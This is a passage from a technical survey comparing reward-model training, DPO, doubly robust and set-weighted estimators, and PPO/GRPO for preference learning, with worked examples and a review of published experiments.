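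With known propensities, the correction removes all of the judge's bias from an average win rate. It cannot do so for scores that are nonlinear functions of the win probabilities, such as Bradley-Terry scores, because the correction is linear. If people prefer one model 90% of the time and the judge predicts 60%, the true log-odds are 2.20 and the judge's are 0.41. The correction multiplies the error of 0.3 by the slope at 60%, which is 4.17, and adds the result to 0.41, giving 1.66 instead of 2.20. For these scores, the correction works well only if the judge's predictions are already fairly accurate.

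### Errors in the same places

In training, both models are usually wrong to some degree, and they tend to be wrong about the same responses. When a response is rare, there are few comparisons to show its quality and few appearances to show its probability. Suppose that $\delta=0.8$ and $\Delta=0.3$ for 10% of the new policy's responses, and that both errors are zero for the rest. The bias is then 0.024, compared with 0.0024 if errors of the same size and frequency occurred independently. On the HH dialogues, the preference models and the estimated logging policy all came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same dataset, which makes shared errors more likely.

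Long responses add to the problem. In the earlier example, where the estimated logging policy makes each of 200 tokens 1% too unlikely, $\delta$ is about $-6.5$. An unclipped correction then replaces the preference model's bias with one about 6.5 times as large in the opposite direction. Clipping prevents this, but the result may then be wrong even if the logging policy is correct.

The hybrids also take more computation than DPO, which needs only the policy, the reference policy and the stored pairs. DRPO also needs a preference model, new samples at every step and often a separately trained estimate of the logging policy. Xu and colleagues report that it takes very little more computation than PPO, since PPO already needs a reward model and samples. Because of hardware limits, they did not use DRPO to train models larger than 1.5 billion parameters. A developer who generates new pairs can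 avoid training the logging-policy estimate by storing each response's probability when sampling it. The propensities are then exact, although the weights can still be too large to use without clipping.

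## Which approach loses more when a model is wrong or data are scarce?

Without a doubly robust correction, errors in a fitted model carry over directly into the trained policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines how the choice between reward-model training and DPO depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. It also examines how many comparisons each method needs when both models are adequate.

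### Four cases with unlimited data

With unlimited comparisons there is no sampling noise, so any remaining loss is bias. Shi and colleagues assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the pairs come from the reference policy, and that each method finds the exact optimum of its own loss. They score a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective both methods share.

Their examples use three responses, two good and one bad. For instance, a bilingual user might like a reply in English or in French, but not one that switches language halfway. Suppose the good replies have reward 1 and the mixed reply has reward 0, the reference policy chooses each of the three a third of the time, and $\beta=0.1$. A restricted model has one adjustable number $u$, and a larger $u$ favours French. A restricted reward model scores the French reply $u$, the English reply $-u$ and the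 mixed reply 0. A restricted policy gives the three replies probabilities proportional to $e^{u}$, $e^{-u}$ and 1. In both models, the mixed reply ranks between the two good replies unless $u=0$, when all three tie.

The table shows the score that each method reaches. The reference policy scores 0.667 and the best possible policy 0.959.

| Restricted model | Reward-model training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
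| Neither | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policy only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward model only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When only the policy is restricted, DPO stays at the reference policy whatever the value of $\beta$, because the preferences cancel out. People choose the French reply over the mixed one 73% of the time, which favours a positive $u$, and choose the English reply over the mixed one equally often, which favours a negative $u$. Reward-model training first learns the correct rewards. Its policy cannot favour both good replies either, but reinforcement learning moves it strongly towards one language, which nearly eliminates the mixed reply. At the optimum, the policy gives one of the good replies more than 99.99% of the time. In general, an accurate reward model leads to the best policy that the network can represent, whereas DPO may miss it, as it did in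 the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues. Here DPO fails even though all pairs are equally common.

Collecting new data during training does not always help. Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy and collects labels for them, but in a numerical example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues found that it ended at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO. This happened even with a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO's objective close to the shared one.

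If the reward model is restricted and the policy is not, the same conflict arises inside the reward model. The reward model then gives all three replies the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged. DPO's policy can express the true rewards, and it learns to give each good reply almost half of the probability.

When both models are restricted in the same way, the two methods choose from the same set of reward functions with the same loss, so they learn the same rewards and end at the same policy. If the restrictions differ, either method can do better, sometimes by accident. In one example, the reward model can produce only one set of scores, 0.1 for French, $-0.1$ for English and 0 for the mixed reply. These scores fit the comparisons slightly worse than DPO's constant implicit reward, but they break the tie between the languages, and reward-model training reaches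 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO. In another example, DPO does better by only about 0.000005, because a reward model that overstates the rewards pushes an already lopsided policy slightly too far.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the method with the better reward function, explicit or implicit, is the better one. Their appendix derives a measure of reward quality for a policy that can express all of the reward model's functions. The final policy improves when the reward model has a smaller squared error on reward differences between responses drawn from that policy. Both methods instead use maximum likelihood, which reduces errors on the logged pairs, and the accidental win shows that fit on those pairs does not determine which reward function is better.

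### Why the policy has the harder function to fit

The four cases don't settle which restriction is more common in practice. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size, because a language model has to choose its words one at a time. The best policy under the KL penalty chooses each token according to

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta},$$

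where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For every earlier token it depends on what may follow:

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta}\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token.

Suppose an answer to an arithmetic question earns reward 1 if the final number is right and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gets it right 90% of the time if it begins with a calculation and 30% of the time if it begins with a guess. A reward model can score the answer from the final number alone, but the policy's probability for each opening must reflect how likely that opening is to lead to a right answer. With $\beta=1$, $q^*$ is $\log(0.9e+0.1)\approx0.93$ for the calculation and $\log(0.3e+0.7)\approx0.42$ for the guess, so the best policy multiplies the odds of starting with a calculation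 by about 1.7. If the reference policy were right more often after a guess, this multiplier would be smaller, even though the reward function would be the same.

This may explain why developers can use reward models much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, which combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Reward-model training still involves the token-level function, because its policy has to represent the same optimum. However, reinforcement learning can sample as many responses as the compute budget allows and score them all with the reward model, while DPO has to learn the token-level function from the human comparisons alone. The argument is therefore most persuasive when comparisons are scarce, but it does not establish that a policy of a given size is too small.

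### A simple reward and a limited number of pairs

Shi and colleagues derive a result about sample size from this argument. If the reward and the policy are both linear in the same features of the whole response, the two methods estimate the same parameters and need the same number of comparisons. The methods differ once the policy has to work token by token.

In the example, each response has two tokens. The first token directly affects the reward through only $k$ of its $d$ features, but its effect on the second token's contribution to the reward can involve all $d$. A reward model takes both tokens as input, so its features already include the effect on the second token and it only has to learn the $k$ direct effects. The policy chooses the first token before the second is generated, so its parameters for the first token must combine both kinds of effect.

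The error for both methods is the average squared mistake in reward differences on the logged pairs:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(r^*(y_{w,i})-r^*(y_{l,i})\big)-\big(\hat r(y_{w,i})-\hat r(y_{l,i})\big)\Big]^2.$$

For DPO, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. With high probability, reward learning achieves an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ if the loss includes a penalty that pushes unneeded parameters to zero. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ in the worst case. So the two bounds measure the same quantity, but one is a ceiling and the other a floor. Ignoring constants, the ceiling for reward learning is below the floor for DPO when

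$$n<\frac{d^2}{k\log d}.$$

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produces 4,096 features for a response, according to Liu and colleagues. If 10 of these matter, the crossing is at about 200,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Ceiling for reward learning | Floor for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.410 |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 200,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

DPO may still have the larger error beyond the point where the bounds cross, because its actual error may be well above its lower bound. Reward learning by ordinary maximum likelihood, without the penalty, also has an error upper bound of order $d/n$. If 100 features matter instead of 10, the bounds cross earlier, at about 20,000 comparisons.

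For the quality of the final policy, the bounds favor reward-model training over a narrower range of sample sizes. Reward-model training loses at most an amount of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$, while DPO loses at least an amount of order $d/n$. If we ignore constants and factors for how evenly the pairs cover the features, the upper bound for reward-model training is below the lower bound for DPO only up to about 15,000 comparisons with 10 relevant features.

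The proof has two weaknesses. First, it requires data that cover all $d$ directions well, which is possible only if the squared length of the feature vectors grows in proportion to $d$. The proof treats this length as a constant, so the hidden constants may depend on $d$. Second, the floor for DPO treats the first token's effect on the second as unknown. In the example, one could calculate that effect from the features and the reference policy, and then penalize DPO's parameters for differing from it. This variant would have as few unknown parameters as the reward model. The result therefore applies to DPO as people normally use it, and does not rule out a better one-stage method.

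The earlier paper *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reached a different result for linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear up to normalization. It found that, apart from a KL-penalty term that both methods share, the lost reward is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for reward-model training and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy parameters and $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 parameters in each model and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's term is smaller with more than about 410,000 comparisons. The analysis does not account for the possibility that only a few parameters may matter.

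Nika and colleagues also found that an inadequate reward model adds a constant loss to reward-model training, while a suitable choice of $\beta$ can control DPO's extra loss. But changing $\beta$ does not help in the bilingual example with a restricted policy, because DPO stays at the reference policy whatever the value of $\beta$.

### Bias and variance without importance weights

In the sparse-reward example, DPO needs more data because its outcome model has more parameters to estimate. Its problem is variance, as with propensity weighting, but the variance does not come from importance weights. Making the logging policy more similar to the new policy would therefore not remove DPO's need for more data.

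The cases with unlimited data fit the comparison even less well, because DPO is the biased method when only the policy is restricted. Incorrect propensities do not cause this bias, since the reference policy generated the pairs. The DPO bound that Xu and colleagues derived alongside DRPO does not cover this case, because it holds only if some available policy expresses the true reward. How much each method loses depends on how well the functions it can fit match the truth.

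### Experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, and used a gold reward model to score how harmless its answers were. They trained on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, evaluated on 2,000 more, and ran every experiment three times. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and restricted the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The unrestricted reward model was the gold model itself.

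The two methods ranked as predicted. Reward-model training did better when the policy was restricted and the gold reward was used, and DPO did better when the reward model was restricted and the policy was not. DPO also did better when both were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the reward model. When neither was restricted, reward-model training gained a clear advantage as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4. Their theory predicts this, because online DPO's objective only approximates the shared objective, and the approximation can get worse as rewards grow.

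These experiments used online DPO, and the gold model supplied the exact preference probability for each new pair. When the reward model was restricted, DPO therefore had continuous access to the gold model, while reward-model training had only a weak imitation of it. This access may explain some of DPO's advantage. The second stage of reward-model training used a regression on reward differences, which is more stable than PPO, instead of PPO itself.

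In a separate experiment on scarce data, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled either for general quality or for safety. With fewer comparisons, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. They apparently trained the reward model without the penalty on unneeded parameters, so the experiment supports the claim that DPO needs more data but does not specifically support sparse rewards as the explanation.

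### A disputed condition on the reference policy

When neither model is restricted, Shi and colleagues find that the two methods agree. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this also depends on the reference policy. They claim that the methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair with preferred response $y_w$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

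This is the condition under which the KL-penalized optimum makes the preferred response more likely than the other one. If the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, the penalty can outweigh the reward.

We can test the claim on the earlier example of a formal and a casual answer, where people prefer the formal answer 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1, and $\beta=1$. Suppose the reference policy gives the formal answer only 10% of the time. The left side of the condition is $-2.2$ and the right side is $-1$, so the condition fails. The KL-penalized optimum gives the formal answer 23% of the time. With enough data, DPO makes the implicit rewards differ by 1, which also gives 23%, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails.

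Yang and colleagues reach a different answer because their proof that the condition is necessary counts only the preferred response as the winner. They point out that DPO can then always lower its loss by making that response more likely. In the example, 27% of the labels mark the other response as the winner, which stops this process. The same step would work when the condition holds, so it would imply that the methods never agree. If the labels were unanimous, an unrestricted reward model would also widen its reward gap without limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid whether or not the condition holds.

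The condition identifies pairs on which both methods may end up favouring the worse response, but it does not determine whether the methods agree. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset violated the condition. The difference between the reference policy's log-probabilities for the two responses had a standard deviation of about 47, whereas the reward term averaged only 0.2. Part of this spread probably reflects length, since a longer response usually has a lower probability whatever its quality.

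Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, requires DPO's implicit rewards to differ by an additional margin. As printed, the margin is proportional to the inverse probabilities of the two responses. It would be enormous for responses of hundreds of tokens, so the implementation presumably rescales it. To test the method, they damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the data, then trained on the rest. The last two columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

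| Share of data used for the damage | Pairs that violate the condition (%) | DPO (%) | Constrained method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9 | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.8 | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 16.0 | 24.3 |

The constrained method beats DPO by 8 to 12 points at every level of damage. The experiment doesn't include reward-model training, so it cannot show that DPO differs from reward-model training. If both use the same reference policy and $\beta$, the formula for the optimum predicts that reward-model training would have the same difficulty.

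### When the logistic link is wrong

Choosing the wrong link function also affects both methods equally. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that this function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference, is logistic. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy.

Suppose the true link is $\tfrac12+\arctan(t)/\pi$, where $t$ is the difference in reward. This link approaches certainty more slowly than the logistic one, as it might if labelers were sometimes careless. Each of two prompts has two responses, whose rewards differ by 1 for the first prompt and 3 for the second. People choose the better response 75% and 90% of the time. Fitting a logistic link to these rates gives reward differences of 1.10 and 2.17. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that chooses evenly, both reward-model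 training and DPO therefore produce a policy that gives the better response 75% and 90% of the time, whereas the true rewards would give 73% and 95%. Changing $\beta$ scales both differences by the same factor, so it cannot correct the policy on both prompts, and more data would not help.

Kallus therefore leaves the link unknown. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. If the policy class contains this optimum $\pi^*$ and the divergence is KL, the preferences must follow

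$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\Psi\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}\right)$$

for some increasing function $\Psi$. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and responses affect the choice only through one number. DPO is the special case that fixes $\Psi$ as a logistic function in advance.

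Kallus proposes three ways to learn the policy without fixing the link function $\Psi$. The first searches for the policy and the increasing function that together make the recorded choices most likely. The second estimates $\Psi$ for each candidate policy by regressing the choices on the index. It is designed so that small errors in this estimate affect the result only through their squares, a property it shares with methods from causal inference. The third treats the task as ranking and does not estimate $\Psi$. Because an unknown $\Psi$ can absorb any scaling of the rewards, a separate step adjusts the policy to the permitted divergence. Kallus tested the methods on simulated data and on Qwen3 language models as a proof of concept.

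Data can identify the link only if they contain enough comparisons among at least three responses. In the example with two responses per prompt, reward differences of 1 and 3 with the arctangent link fit the choices exactly as well as differences of 1.10 and 2.17 with the logistic link. With a third response, the reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Enough of these constraints determine the link up to scale.

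An unknown link also does not help a policy that cannot express the optimum. In the bilingual example, a positive index favours the good reply when a French reply is paired with a mixed one, but the bad reply when a mixed reply is paired with an English one. The two kinds of pair average to 50%, so the best-fitting link is flat whatever the policy's leaning, and the comparisons cannot distinguish one leaning from another.

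## What do experiments comparing the approaches show?

Most experiments compare only two or three of the methods. Bhargava and colleagues ran the direct method, IPS, a doubly robust estimator, reward-model training and DPO on the same simulated problems. They scored each policy by how often a person reordering its list of responses left the first one in place. The list contains $K$ of the $L$ possible responses, so with $K=2$ the data are ordinary preference pairs.

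### Weighting the set instead of the order

Plain IPS weights each logged list by the new policy's probability of producing that list in that order, divided by the logging policy's. With seven possible responses there are 42 ordered pairs and 5,040 orderings of all seven, so the probabilities become small and the weights vary widely. But the person's choice depends only on which responses are in the list, not on how the policy ordered them. Bhargava and colleagues use this fact in an estimator they call SetIPS:

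$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SetIPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nu(S_i\mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i\mid x_i)}\,\pi(a_i^*\mid S_i,x_i).$$

Here $\nu(S\mid x)$ is the probability that the new policy produces the set $S$ in any order, and $\nu_0$ is that probability for the logging policy. The last factor is the probability that the new policy ranks the person's favourite, $a^*$, first, given $S$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The logging policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each policy draws two without replacement. The log contains A followed by C, and the person prefers C. Plain IPS records a zero because the person did not prefer the first response. SetIPS still uses the choice of C. Both policies produce the set of A and C with probability 0.325, so the weight is 1, and the pair contributes the new policy's chance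 of putting C ahead of A. For plain IPS, the weights would be 0.625 for A then C and 1.6 for C then A. When the list contains every possible response, there is only one set, so all SetIPS weights equal 1.

The formula has a small flaw in its last factor, which Bhargava and colleagues compute as the favourite's probability divided by the total probability of the set. In the example this gives $0.5/0.7=0.71$, but a policy that draws without replacement puts C first in 62% of the lists that contain A and C. SetIPS is therefore not exactly unbiased in general when the list leaves some responses out, contrary to their proof. Using the correct conditional probability would fix this.

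The doubly robust version, SetDR, adds a correction to the direct method's estimate:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SetDR}}(\pi)=\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nu(S_i\mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i\mid x_i)}\big(\pi(a_i^*\mid S_i,x_i)-\hat r(x_i,S_i)\big),$$

where $\hat r(x,S)$ is the reward model's prediction of how often the new policy's first response would win, given the set.

### Estimating values with seven responses

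The synthetic tests have seven possible responses, and the true reward is a linear function of 16 features. Each of 50 runs draws a new reward function, a fairly good logging policy and five policies to evaluate. The stated settings imply that the odds between two responses often change by a factor of more than a thousand from the logging policy to an evaluated policy, so variance is a problem for IPS even with so few responses.

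When the reward model used the correct features, SetDR had the smallest absolute error and ordinary DR the second smallest. When the list contained all seven responses, plain IPS was the worst, while SetIPS did well. All the estimators improved with more data.

Bhargava and colleagues then made the reward model wrong by adding random noise to its features. As the noise grew, the direct method became worse than the IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected. At a noise level of 1, the direct method was the worst estimator at every list length. That is a severe error, since the features have a standard deviation of only about 0.33. The experiment confirms the direction predicted by the bandit theory, but it doesn't show how wrong a realistic reward model would be.

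A second measure counted how many pairs of policies each method ranked in the wrong order. This measure could also be applied to the objectives of reward-model training and DPO, which do not estimate a probability of winning. SetDR was among the best methods throughout, as was the direct method when its features were correct.

The test on real text used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular language models. Bhargava and colleagues computed how likely two models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, were to write each response. They treated Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of the two, from pure Phi-3 to pure Llama 3. SetIPS had the smallest error whenever the list contained more than two responses. DR and SetDR came next, with almost identical errors, and plain IPS had the largest error at every list length.

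The direct method did well with pairs, but this is little evidence in its favor. The best two responses to most prompts were about equally good, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was nearly right, and the importance weights only added noise. The reward model was also weak because it was linear in 768 features and was trained on only 500 prompts, so its errors probably included variance as well as bias.

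Phi-3 did not write the Nectar responses, and the test treats the seven given responses as the only possible ones. The test therefore avoids the main difficulty of free text, which is that a new policy may write a response that is not in the log.

### A good estimator and a good training objective

Bhargava and colleagues also trained policies on 1,000 logged lists in three synthetic problems that differed in logging policy and list length. DPO was among the best methods in all three, although it doesn't estimate a policy's value. SetDR came second. The direct method, which here maximizes the predicted chance of winning instead of the predicted reward, sometimes beat reward-model training.

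The problems suit DPO because the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the same features as the reward, up to normalization, so the policy can express the true reward exactly. The reference policy also generated the data. Neither of the conditions that made DPO fail in the examples of Gopalan and colleagues is therefore present. With preference pairs, DPO and reward-model training would reach the same policy if both were optimized fully. DPO's loss is convex in the policy's parameters here, while the expected reward is not concave, so DPO's advantage may simply reflect easier optimization. The results also come from a single run without error bars, and they provide little evidence about bias or variance.

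An estimator can be more accurate for evaluation yet worse for optimization, because different errors matter for each. Suppose two policies have true values of 0.50 and 0.55. Estimates of 0.60 and 0.65 are both off by 0.10 but identify the better policy, while estimates of 0.53 and 0.52 are off by only 0.03 but favor the worse one. An optimizer also tends to find policies whose values are overestimated, as in the earlier example of 1,000 equally good responses. It also has to follow the objective's gradient, which can be noisy or lead to a poor local optimum even when the estimate is unbiased.

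Language models show the same separation. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained four reward models and used each to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter language model. They varied the reward model's size and its training data, which was either UltraFeedback or a larger mixture. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly. The best-of-16 column covers only the benchmarks that need long answers, so its scores are not on the same scale as those in the last column.

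| Reward model | RewardBench | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score led to the worst policy. The larger UltraFeedback model gained 4.2 points with best-of-16 but only 0.6 after PPO, mostly from school mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlate with worse policies.

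### Prompts without preference labels

A reward model can score responses to unlabelled prompts, which DPO cannot use. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, measured this advantage on synthetic contextual bandits. They compared DPO with two forms of reward-model training, one using only the labelled prompts and the other using ten times as many unlabelled prompts. All three used the same preference data. The figures show how far each policy's average reward fell short of the best possible, over ten runs excluding the best and worst.

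| Problem | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features for policy and reward | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The linear problems have 20 preferences, four actions and a prompt that is a single number. The neural problem has 50 preferences, ten actions and a prompt of 50 numbers.

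Li, Xu and Yu explain the ranking by counting sources of error. All the methods have error from the learned reward and from the finite sample of prompts. Their bound for DPO adds a third source, which is using only the logged responses instead of averaging over everything the policy might produce. However, they treat DPO as maximizing a predicted reward over the logged responses, while DPO's loss fits the policy to the recorded choices.

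In the first row of the table, the policy and the reward use the same features and the reference policy is uniform, so all three methods have exactly the same optimum, and extra prompts cannot change it. The reported differences must therefore come from incomplete optimization. This is plausible because with $\beta=0.01$ the policy's parameters have to grow to 100 times the size of the reward's.

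In the row with different features, the policy cannot express the reward, and using a reward model reduces the shortfall by 42%. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that reward-model training does better when only the policy is restricted, and the cause is bias. Extra prompts add little here because 20 prompts already cover a line fairly well. In the neural problem, extra prompts reduce the remaining shortfall by 43%, and twice as many prompts as preferences are enough for most of that gain. Fifty prompts are a sparse sample of a 50-dimensional space, so a policy trained only on them has no training signal elsewhere, while the reward model can supply a target for each new prompt. The error that the extra prompts reduce comes from sampling prompts and is unrelated to importance weights.

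Large preference datasets already contain many prompts, and adding more seems to bring little benefit. Ivison and colleagues found that adding mathematics and programming prompts to UltraFeedback did not improve the overall average. Prompts aimed at a single test did help. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, rose from 46% to 62% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set.

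### PPO against DPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), the best-known early comparison on language models, covers dialogue, safety and programming. It also tests iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses with the current model, labels them and trains again.

| Task and measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
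| HH dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS introductory programming, solved in 5 attempts (%) | 38.6 | n/a | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContest, solved with 10 submissions (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

PPO's largest advantage is in programming, but those results do not test the direct method, because PPO's reward came from running the code against test cases. There was no reward model, so there was no estimation bias. On CodeContest, DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model had not written. On APPS, iterative DPO used the same test cases as PPO to label five programs per problem, and when all five failed, it took a correct solution from the dataset as the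 winner. The two methods therefore differed in where their responses came from and how they used the test results.

The dialogue and safety results are more relevant here because PPO used a learned reward model. On HH, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28% when it was compared with iterative DPO, which trains on fresh samples, so fresh samples explain part of PPO's advantage.

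The safety experiments also suggest that DPO performs worse when the reference policy differs from the policies that generated the pairs. A model trained on general instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO. When Xu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned that model on the safe answers in the preference dataset before applying DPO, the figure rose to 71.8%. The gain could come from the closer match between the reference policy and the data, or from the direct training on safe answers.

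Tuning made a larger difference than the choice of method. On the introductory APPS problems, a basic version of PPO solved 18.0%, far fewer than the model solved before training. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference policy to 44.4%. If only the basic version had been tested, PPO would have ranked below iterative DPO.

Ivison and colleagues kept more things equal by training the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs and prompts for both methods. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in programming, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its lead in safety came entirely from one dataset of chatbot comparisons,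 where it was 12 points ahead. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

Even here, PPO generated new responses during training and DPO did not, so the 0.7 points reflect fresh samples and a different optimizer as well as the reward model. The choice of data mattered more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) concludes from such results that preference data matter more than the algorithm, and that PPO is most useful when the data cover few of the responses a policy might need.

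### Fresh samples or a different loss

DPO can also use newly generated responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss but varied how often the model that generates the responses is updated. They compared this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. All the runs started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses. The last column shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 as the judge.

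| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, all responses from the initial model | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, generator updated every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Updating the generator raised DPO's win rate on chat by 30 points. Changing the loss from DPO to GRPO lowered it by 8 points, and in mathematics the difference between the two losses was within the standard error. Every row used the same source of scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the samples' age better than the 2024 comparisons of PPO and DPO do. In mathematics, old samples still lowered performance by about 5 points even though the checker's scores have no estimation error, so reward-model bias alone cannot explain the gap.

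Online DPO with a reward model fits a reward model to human choices, or takes one from elsewhere, and then trains the policy on that model's rankings of the policy's own responses. This is no longer DPO in the sense of the original comparison. In the bandit analogy, it is a direct method with a classification loss in its second stage.

The same difficulty affects *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), which compares 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs with 2-billion-parameter models. Each algorithm had the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings. DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N training and the simple policy-gradient method REINFORCE ranked highest, above PPO. But the paper's version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so the result suggests that PPO is hard to tune, not that a reward model is unnecessary. The judge was also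 only 70% accurate and compared responses to 200 prompts per model.

Results from recent comparisons on small models vary in the size and even the direction of the difference. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.1% for DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 54.4%, so reinforcement learning does not explain all of DPO's deficit. On MATH, a harder test on which the same models had not trained, the five methods compared were within 0.54 points of each other.

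Rankings also changed with scale. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, scored 38.7% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, the lowest of those five methods. At 7 billion it scored 85.8%, the highest of the methods tested, ahead of DPO at 83.9%. The study did not include reinforcement learning at 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the 9-point lead persists.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores over eight kinds of task, which neither PPO nor DPO changed much. One 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.84 before either method was applied, 4.94 after PPO and 4.70 after DPO. The corresponding scores were 6.33, 6.23 and 6.45 for another, and 7.35, 7.37 and 7.39 for a third model.

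### The same comparisons and the same loss

The most carefully controlled test is *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025). It compares an offline and an online method that use the same DPO loss, starting model, human comparisons and training settings. The offline method applies DPO to the human comparisons. The online method fits a reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy. It then draws 25 responses to each prompt from the policy and applies DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. On TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

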